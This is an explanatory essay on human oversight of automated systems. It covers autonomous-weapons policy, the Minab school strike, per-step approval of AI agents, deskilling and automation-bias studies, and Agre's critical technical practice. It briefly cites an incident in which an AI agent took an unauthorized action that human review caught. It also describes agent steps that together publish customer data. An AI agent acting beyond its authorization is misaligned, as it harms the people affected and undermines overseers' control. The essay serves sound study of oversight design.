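US policy does not require a person to approve every target. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. "Human judgment" means that people decide, with care and within the law of war, how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control.

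Suppose a commander sends out a drone that will search a stretch of desert for an hour and attack any tank it recognises. She has judged that the enemy has tanks there and that civilians have left, but she will never see the particular tanks it destroys. This could count as an appropriate level of judgement under the directive, even though she is in the loop for the mission but not for each attack.

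*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also explains that the directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone has activated it. People often call the semi-autonomous kind "human in the loop", even where nobody can stop the weapon after launch. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a British training card on military ethics, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot is in the loop only to identify a hostile aircraft and fire. The missile then guides itself to a set volume of space, finds the aircraft with its own radar and steers towards it.

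Other parts of the directive are more definite. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that fire at objects, not people, to defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks. In such an attack, missiles may arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. Testing must give confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must notify Congress.

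The directive applies only to weapons, so software that ranks possible targets for people to approve seems to fall outside it, even if that ranking largely determines what a pilot bombs.

A Pentagon official was more reassuring in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's text contains no such requirement. According to the British training card, US defence policy promises a human in the loop in those words only in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which covers decisions to use nuclear weapons.

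On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version.

Congress may define the human role more closely. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would need a way to supervise a system and intervene, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind how it selects targets. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version gives the Pentagon more freedom, and in the summer Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would win final passage.

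A clearer rule would still have to be followed. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's existing guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The number of such weapons is likely to grow. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

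### Maven and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven uses AI to combine intelligence from many sources and suggest possible targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google employees protested against in 2018.

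Early in the war, a US strike on a girls' school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children. The people who have publicly explained the strike have very different knowledge and interests.

Press reports that cite US officials, including Newsweek's, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a preliminary US military investigation also blamed outdated intelligence, which did not reflect that the building had long been a school. The Pentagon had not released the investigation's findings by 26 November, so the public knows them only second-hand. The head of US Central Command has confirmed that AI tools processed intelligence during the campaign, but not that they did so for this strike.

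Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

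These accounts contradict one another less than they seem to. If a database listed the school as a military building, software could process the entry as designed and still recommend the school. Palantir's denial and the officials' complaint that people relied too much on the system could then both be true. Amodei may also be right that a human decided, but this doesn't tell us whether that person could have noticed the mistake. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what the approver saw, how long they had, and whether anyone compared the entry with a recent picture. According to the LessWrong post, openly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building.

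### One target every 86 seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to imagine a single officer with 86 seconds to decide whether people live or die, but the time per target depends on how many people share the work. If *n* reviewers are on duty at once and each target goes to one of them, the average time for each target is

*n* × 86,400 ÷ 1,000 seconds.

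| Reviewers on duty at once | Average time for each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 3 | 4 minutes 19 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes 24 seconds |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes |

Three reviewers could therefore give each target slightly more time than the first benefits office gave a suspicious bank deposit. But a military review usually has several stages, and the formula applies to each stage separately. If fifty analysts prepare the files and one commander approves them all, the analysts have over an hour per target, but the commander still has 86 seconds and is mostly judging the analysts' summary.

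The time a target spends in the process also differs from the time anyone spends looking at it. In The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery describes a military that processes about a thousand potential targets a day and may need less than four hours to prepare its next strike. If each target took four hours, about 167 would be in progress at any moment (1,000 ÷ 24 × 4), and each could spend most of that time waiting. But planners may have studied some targets for months before the war, and the rate on the first day would then greatly understate the attention those targets received.

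The rate of strikes therefore can't show whether people were rubber-stamping them. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran and that people have not dropped out of the loop. By contrast, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US policy group ARI, argues that under realistic conditions, automation bias, short decision times and the speed of machines turn supervision by people on the loop into rubber-stamping. Either could be right about a particular headquarters, and staffing records and review logs would help show which.

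As in the benefits office, more time helps only if reviewers have a separate source to check. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 entries are out of date. Reviewers who consult only the database containing them will miss nearly all 20, whether they have a minute or an hour. A reviewer with a recent photograph might recognise a school in less than a minute. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, notes that commanders and operators are generally supposed to verify AI output independently. To do this for 1,000 targets a day, an army needs both enough reviewers and separate evidence for them to use.

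### Uri Maoz's objection to human approval

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) sees a more basic problem than lack of time. In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the Italian version of his article, he argues that human control over AI warfare is an illusion because nobody fully understands how these systems work inside. The person approving a strike can see which target the system chose but cannot know why. The LessWrong post describes this as an "intention gap" and says the Minab strike was close to what Maoz warned about.

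A hypothetical case shows why an overseer needs to know the reason for a recommendation. An officer asks a system for targets whose loss would disrupt the enemy's supplies, and it recommends a depot. She approves because the depot holds ammunition. But the system ranked it highly because the explosion would also block a road that brings food to a town, and its scoring counts any interrupted delivery as a success. Her approval of this target may be defensible, but she has also let through a way of choosing targets that she would have rejected had she known about it, and it will shape later recommendations.

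Commanders have always relied on people whose thinking they can't inspect, so complete insight can't be the standard for relying on a model. But a commander can question a human analyst, who has had similar training, knows what the war is for and may be punished for a reckless answer. A model can also give a reason when asked, but that reason may not match the calculation behind its recommendation.

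The Minab strike fits Maoz's argument less well than the LessWrong post suggests. If the preliminary finding is right, the mistake was a false statement about a building, which an approver could have checked without knowing how the model works. His argument is stronger where the approver has no such fact to check, such as when a system estimates how many civilians a strike will kill or ranks one target above another.

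It also gives no reason to remove the approver, because people would then have one fewer chance to stop the same opaque system. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. This is an argument for keeping people involved as a source of friction, one of the roles in Crootof and colleagues' list, and it could hold even if approvers caught few errors. But approval creates little friction if the officer's main task is to keep up with the system.

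A weak approval step can make everyone else less careful. Küsters and Conradie, in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, argue that oversight of military AI satisfies the human-in-the-loop requirement in name while incentives, automation bias and the systems' opacity undermine it. Green made the same argument about human oversight of government algorithms. If planners accept older intelligence because somebody will approve each strike, and the approver assumes the planners have checked it, the approval may do more harm than good. So an army should keep the approval step but test it, for example by slipping outdated entries into an exercise and counting how many the approvers catch.

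### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

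Both sides could claim to support human control, but they meant different things by it. Anthropic's limit on weapons applied to each use of force. The Congressional Research Service uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so the limit meant Claude should not carry out that whole sequence on its own. The limit also left a private company with some say over how the military used its product.

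The Pentagon took human control to mean control by the chain of command. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The White House's June memorandum took the same position, instructing agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. In this view, a supplier's veto weakens human control because it takes a decision away from officers who answer to an elected government.

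Neither meaning ensures that anybody judges a target well. The commander who sent a drone into the desert is fully responsible for it, and the chain of command is intact, yet nobody looked at the tanks. Anthropic's limit allows a person to approve a target in 86 seconds from an outdated database. If Amodei is right that a human made the final decision, the Minab strike did not cross that limit. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, puts more weight on whether the people who use these systems can exercise appropriate judgement.

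Anthropic probably knows better than most officers how its model fails, which is a reason to listen to the company. But a contract is a poor way to settle a public question, because another supplier may accept the terms the first refused. A statute would bind every supplier and the Pentagon. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, suggested to NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human's central role into law.

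### Why approving every step breaks down

AI agents can be hard to follow because of the length of the tasks they complete, as well as their speed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a person, though an agent may finish much sooner.

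METR also found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continued, they would grow roughly tenfold in a year, but the people who check the work would not read any faster.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a company's customer records to a new database, and the agent needs 400 commands. If she takes 30 seconds to judge each one, she spends three hours and twenty minutes on approvals. With five such agents running at once, she would need almost 17 hours. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) concludes that human intervention in such work can't be continuous, because it would cancel the efficiency automation was supposed to bring.

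She will probably soon spend less than 30 seconds on each command. Nearly all the commands are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder or running a test. After two hundred of these, she expects the next one to be harmless too, much as radiologists who rarely see a cancer need stronger signs to suspect one. Approving a command also lets the work continue, while if she refuses, she must work out what the agent should do instead.

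Even a developer who reads every command carefully can lack the context to judge it. At step 60, the agent copies the customer table into a test folder, which is a sensible precaution. At step 310, it makes the test folder public so that another program can read it, which would be fine if the folder still held only test data. Together, the two steps publish the customers' addresses, but the developer would have to remember a command from 250 steps earlier to notice. Similarly, a commander who approves strikes one by one can miss their combined effect on a town.

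Many tools let the developer approve a whole class of commands in advance or turn off all approval requests. If she does either and watches the screen, she moves from in the loop to on the loop. If she goes to lunch instead, she is out of the loop until she returns, and the agent may have finished by then.

### Approving plans and checking results

The developer can approve the plan instead of the steps. Before the agent starts, she reads a page that lists which records it will move, in what order, and what it will leave alone. She can still change the whole course of the work at that point, and a page is short enough to read properly. But the plan can't cover everything the agent will find, so it needs limits, and the agent has to come back to her when it reaches one. The Department of Defense directive applies a similar principle to weapons, which must stop or request more input when they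 can't finish an attack within the intended time and area.

Cheng and Cheng propose a separate software component, shared by all the agents in an organisation, to handle their requests to people. Its designers decide when an agent must consult a person, which person it consults, what that person can do and which channel the request goes through. An agent might have to ask before an action with a large financial effect, in an unfamiliar situation, or when its confidence falls below a set level. The person might approve or reject the action, supply missing information or only observe. Because the rules are stored outside the individual agents, the organisation can change them once for all its agents and keep a single record of what people decided.

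This design does not show that people review better under it, and parts of it could fail in familiar ways. If low confidence triggers a request for help, an agent that is wrong but highly confident will not trigger one. When an agent does send a request, it also describes the task and its proposed action, so the reviewer could end up "of the loop", relying on evidence and options from the system she is supposed to check. She needs at least to be able to open the files herself.

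Checking the finished work has a different advantage, which is that mistakes are more common there. A long and difficult task often goes wrong, whereas a single command is almost never dangerous. At the limit of a model's time horizon, half of its attempts fail by definition. In the arithmetic of review, *p* is then 50%, and the developer's review helps as long as she rejects a larger share of the bad results than of the good ones. Finding mistakes regularly also keeps her alert.

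The developer will struggle to tell good results from bad ones without redoing three days of work. Automatic tests help, but they do not catch everything. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents perform substantially worse when evaluators score their work as a whole instead of by an algorithm. The developer might compare the number of customers before and after the move, then open fifty records at random in both databases. She should choose these checks herself, because an agent that misunderstood the task is likely to write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

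Checking an agent's work at the end doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo. The developer can throw away a faulty copy of a database, but she can't recall an email to every customer or unpublish addresses that strangers have already downloaded. Such actions need separate approval beforehand, even if the rest of the task is routine. If an agent asks for approval four times a day instead of 400, the developer has time to check what each request would do. A 2026 incident report from the UK AI Security Institute illustrates how human review can still catch an agent's unauthorized action.

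A company will also want to remove gates as its agents improve. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that an agent can safely take them without approval. That is reasonable if the approvals were careful, but a developer who clicked "yes" to everything would leave the same record. The company should therefore audit a sample of those approvals before it removes a gate.

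## Does working in the loop change a person's own judgement?

Working with an AI system can change how people judge cases, even before they see its answer. Experiments have produced this effect within a single session. After experienced doctors in Poland began using AI regularly, they found fewer growths when working without it. Evidence that such changes last is much weaker. A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI.

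Studies can show different effects depending on when they test people. A caseworker who follows the score on her screen may have been influenced only in that decision. But if she then judges the next case differently before its score appears, the influence has carried over. To show a lasting change, researchers would have to test her again after the office switched the model off, and few have done so.

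### The Polish colonoscopy study

Bainbridge warned that skills fade when a machine does the work. The best-known evidence that this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the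 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The change in workload was harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired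 or hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to settle this.

Osmani also doubted that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called this "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on the AI to spot growths may concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining, which does no harm as long as she can still spot growths when the AI is off. The Polish figures suggest that some doctors had become worse at spotting growths without it. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating. Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence that medical AI erodes skill.

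Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether a loss of skill persists. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

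| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone, but their trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

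### Learning a machine's bias

A person's idea of what is normal can shift while their skill stays the same. Amoore argues that this happens to people who work with algorithms. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested a similar claim in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. This made individual answers hard to predict, but the network could still gain a little accuracy by guessing the more common one.

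Another 50 people then did the task with the network. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot mainly wanted to know whether people's first answers would shift over time, and they did. People had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, and their first answers averaged 56.3% while working with it (standardised effect size 0.84).

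Other groups of 50 saw answers from people instead, or received a false description of where the answers came from.

| Answers came from | Participants believed they came from | Share of "more sad" first answers, first to last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
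| People | A person | No significant change | 11% |

The network influenced people partly because its answers were more biased than human answers, and partly because people gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI. The same human answers shifted people's judgement when they were labelled "AI" but had no measurable effect when people knew their true source. Because the human answers were less biased than the network's, the experiment doesn't show that people pick up more bias from a machine than from an equally biased person.

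In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, and one algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points. Among 120 participants, estimates made before seeing the algorithm's answer rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high (effect size 0.28). In a follow-up, 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm, and for longer, averaged 5 points too high (effect size 0.72). People adopted only part of the algorithm's error, but they adopted more of it with longer exposure. Participants in the main experiment also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them, so asking reviewers whether a system affects their judgement may reveal little.

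The third experiment tested a social judgement. Glickman and Sharot showed 100 people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. The participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

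All these changes carried over to judgements that people made without seeing the machine's answer. But Glickman and Sharot tested those judgements during or soon after exposure to the machine, and say that nobody yet knows how long the bias lasts. Most participants also had no training in the task and no evidence beyond what was on the screen. A caseworker can phone a claimant for more information, which may protect the caseworker from the bias.

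### How does a risk score change which facts matter?

A score can also change a decision by making one consideration more prominent. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, asked 340 judges to sentence a fictional defendant convicted of a drug offence. The judges read the same case except for whether the defendant was relatively poor or well off, and whether the file included an assessment of the risk of reoffending.

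Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* reports that, without the assessment, the probability that a judge would choose jail or prison was 45.8% for the poor defendant and 59.5% for the well-off one. With it, the figures were 61.2% and 44.4%. Skeem and colleagues think that judges without the assessment treated poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, while judges with it treated poverty as a sign that the defendant would commit another. The assessment contained no instruction to do this. It seems to have moved their attention from how much the defendant was to blame to what he might do next, so they judged the same fact with a different goal in mind.

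Each judge sentenced one defendant on paper, so the experiment shows a momentary influence. Skeem and colleagues chose a borderline case, and they expect a weaker effect in a courtroom, where judges have more information and meet the people involved.

Advice can also lower the amount of evidence people want before they act. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared two designs in an experiment with 290 people. One recommended an answer and the other presented hypotheses for people to assess. The analysis used signal detection theory, which measures people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from the amount of evidence they need before choosing one. Overall performance was the same with both designs, but people who received recommendations required less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. A benefits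 office that tracked only its caseworkers' overall accuracy would miss a shift like this, even if more honest claimants were losing their payments.

A score doesn't always narrow attention. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 children reported to a US child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers had minutes to decide whether to investigate each report. For randomly chosen families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that used the family's past records to estimate the risk that the agency would take the child into foster care within two years.

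When the teams saw the score, their notes more often mentioned timing, such as whether a problem was new (up 4.3 percentage points), and siblings and custody (up 4.1 points, though this could be chance). The teams did not simply investigate more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved them the work of piecing together a family's history and left more time to consider what had changed. The social workers also had the caller's current report, which the model lacked, and they discussed it as a group. The judges had a short written case and no colleagues to consult, which may be why the two results point in different directions.

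### How agreement can look like accuracy

An office may not notice a shift in its reviewers' judgement if it uses their decisions to evaluate the model. Suppose the benefits office's model flags 100 claimants, of whom 60 are hiding earnings and 40 are honest. The caseworker confirms all 60 correct flags and 30 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other ten because she recognises that they involve student loans. The office has no other record of who was honest, so it counts 90 of the 100 flags as correct.

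It then retrains the model on her decisions. The new model stops flagging student loans and flags more cases like the ones she confirmed. She was right about 60 of the 90 cases she confirmed, so about 67 of the next 100 people flagged are hiding earnings and 33 are honest. If she keeps confirming cases like these, she will confirm all 100.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
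| Claimants flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flags she confirms | 90 | 100 |
| Accuracy judged by her decisions | 90% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 67% |
| Honest claimants who lose payments | 30 | 33 |

The new model scores perfectly, yet three more honest people lose their money. Her ten real corrections improved the model, but the 30 mistakes she let through went into the training data as correct answers. Her perfect agreement with the new model may also make her more confident in it.

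The face experiment included a mild version of this problem. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on people's answers, it scored 69% when judged against such answers and 66% when judged against the truth. The same kind of network trained on correct answers scored 96%. The gap between 69% and 66% is small, but the people who gave the answers had never seen the network's output. Reviewers who have seen a model's output may share more of its errors. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes this cycle in hiring. In experiments, people who worked with a moderately biased language model copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and such decisions can end up in the data used to train the next model.

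Comparisons between people with and without AI can mislead in a similar way. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced. Afterwards, during the same months, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. The later figures alone make AI appear helpful, but both are below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI because their doctors' unaided performance has already declined. If the heavier workload caused the decline, however, the comparison within the same months is fairer, and the AI did help.

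To check a score's accuracy independently, someone has to measure an outcome that the reviewers don't decide. The child-protection score predicts removal from the home, which the agency itself decides, so workers who trusted the score could have made it look accurate by removing the children it rated as high risk. Grimon and Mills looked at hospital records instead. Injury admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the overall rate of investigation had not changed.

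### When people learn from AI, correct it or ignore it

The same process that leads people to pick up a machine's bias can also improve their judgement. In the dot experiment, people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points, again before seeing its answer. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI performed better after training than those trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors and relied on existing records, so the AI-trained group may simply have been more able.

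Good AI can also discourage learning. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its advice blindly and did not improve. Those with the weaker AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and became better at the task.

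People can notice that a score is wrong even when nobody tells them. Chouldechova (2022) co-wrote a study of a child-maltreatment hotline where a technical fault caused the system to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff had generally moved closer to the model's assessments after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the fault had distorted the score. They still used enough of their own judgement to resist some of the errors.

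Other professionals hardly use the score at all. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where caseworkers, some with access to a risk score, discussed 207 reports. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they tended to explain it away, saying it relied too much on a family's past or missed the context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and they found no principled resistance to the tool.

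This could be sound judgement or too much distrust, and we can't tell which from the transcripts because they don't record what happened to the children. In Grimon and Mills's trial, workers did well without following the score closely, and the researchers estimate that the workers did better than the algorithm would have alone. By contrast, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that a high score did change decisions in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors with access to the score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

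People who distrust the machine too much lose its help when it is right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that reluctance to use the AI may be one reason the experienced doctors in their study gained nothing from it. They note that some doctors found the AI's sound signal disturbing and that false alarms can be exhausting.

### What is it like to be the reviewer?

There is much more commentary than data on how reviewers feel. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who used AI. Those whose work required a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. Some described a "fog" or "buzzing" after long exchanges with the tools, and had to step away from the computer. People who could confidently hand over repetitive tasks felt much better. The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, since people who oversee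 more AI may also have more demanding jobs.

Hallsworth expects the opposite problem, boredom, among people such as compliance officers who approve nearly everything a model has already sorted. He also predicts resentment. A radiologist who used to interpret scans, for example, may dislike watching a machine do the part of the job she valued and might start rejecting its answers out of irritation. Both predictions are plausible, but he offers no measurements of either boredom or resentment. The classic vigilance experiments measured how many signals people missed, not how bored they were.

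Even less is known about moral distress, the strain of taking part in something one believes to be wrong. Debby Day has described being pressed to work faster than she thought right at Cigna, but this is one person's testimony, and nobody seems to have measured how common such distress is among people who review automated decisions. Such a measurement would also be hard to interpret. A caseworker who feels uneasy about suspending a payment after a four-minute review still sees a difference between what she is expected to do and what she thinks is right, so she is not entirely of the loop. A colleague who feels no unease may have better working conditions, or may have stopped looking for mistakes.

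## How can a person keep independent judgement inside the system?

A reviewer can protect her judgement by deciding before she sees the machine's answer, looking for evidence the machine did not select, and finding out later whether she or the machine was right. The first habit has the best experimental support, but it only partly works. All three take time, which usually only a manager can grant. A reviewer whose training matches the system's assumptions may also not notice that anything needs checking.

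### Philip Agre's notebook

Philip Agre described having that last problem in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997). He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist.

As a student he had the freedom that the caseworker in the first benefits office lacks. A foundation that supported military research paid him for five years and let him follow his own interests. He still could not find an original thesis topic. Whenever he thought about how a machine might learn a concept, he arrived at the same mathematical structure, which other researchers had already worked out. Reading in other fields did not help, because he read every book as the description of a mechanism.

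AI's vocabulary made alternatives hard even to state. "Planning" meant a particular technique, in which a program assembles a list of actions and then carries them out, but researchers also used the word for any orderly behaviour. If someone objected that people don't get through a morning by executing such lists, researchers took this as a denial that people's mornings have any order.

Agre got some distance from his field's way of thinking by keeping a notebook. For a couple of years he wrote down small episodes from his own life in as much detail as he could remember, and named the patterns he saw. He called a minor, recurring trouble a "hassle", such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit while he washed up. After writing one down he noticed others, and the details led him to questions he had not set out to ask. He also read philosophers and sociologists, with little success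 until he stopped translating their ideas into specifications for a machine and learned their language.

Agre then tried to build an alternative with his fellow student David Chapman. Their program, Pengi, played a video game by responding to each situation as it arose, without planning ahead. A few years later, Agre saw that Pengi still relied on a view of its world from above, as conventional programs did. He concluded that nobody can break completely with the field that trained them.

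Agre therefore asked practitioners for a "critical technical practice" rather than a revolution. They would go on building systems while examining the assumptions behind them. When a project keeps running into the same difficulty, they ask whether a mistaken idea is causing it. They judge a colleague's work by how seriously the colleague deals with its difficulties, even if they reject its premises. In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, Masis (2025) interprets Agre as treating AI as a mathematical kind of philosophy whose metaphors have a history and could have been different.

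This is one man's memoir, and he credits good fortune as well as effort. He also thought by 1997 that the path was probably no longer his own. A caseworker could borrow his notebook more easily than the rest of his approach. Her screen puts wages, loan repayments and a flatmate's share of the rent into one category, "regular deposits". Keeping notes on actual claimants would show her how much the deposits in that category differ.

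### Why do some people question their field and others not?

*Critical Technical Awakenings* (Malik and Malik, 2021) compares Agre with two other computer scientists. Kentaro Toyama oversaw at least ten educational technology projects for Microsoft in India, and found that none of them made up for a lack of good teachers. The cryptographer Phil Rogaway began to doubt his field in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how little privacy ordinary people had online. Most of Rogaway's colleagues knew the same facts but did not think those facts reflected on cryptographers.

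Malik and Malik infer that evidence alone rarely changes how people see their work. They draw on the educator Jack Mezirow, who studied women returning to college in mid-life and described ten stages of personal change. The first is a dilemma that a person's existing assumptions can't resolve. A later one is discovering that other people have had the same doubts, and Malik and Malik find this stage missing from all three computer scientists' accounts. They also think Agre stopped too early, because he learned to respect philosophers and sociologists but said little about the knowledge of people outside universities. They warn against giving up technical work altogether, since someone who knows the methods can explain a criticism in terms that colleagues will accept.

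Their cases all come from people who did change, so we can't learn from them what would change people who haven't. Malik and Malik think critical technical practice has mostly been neglected outside design research, though *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (2025) cites several later uses in machine learning.

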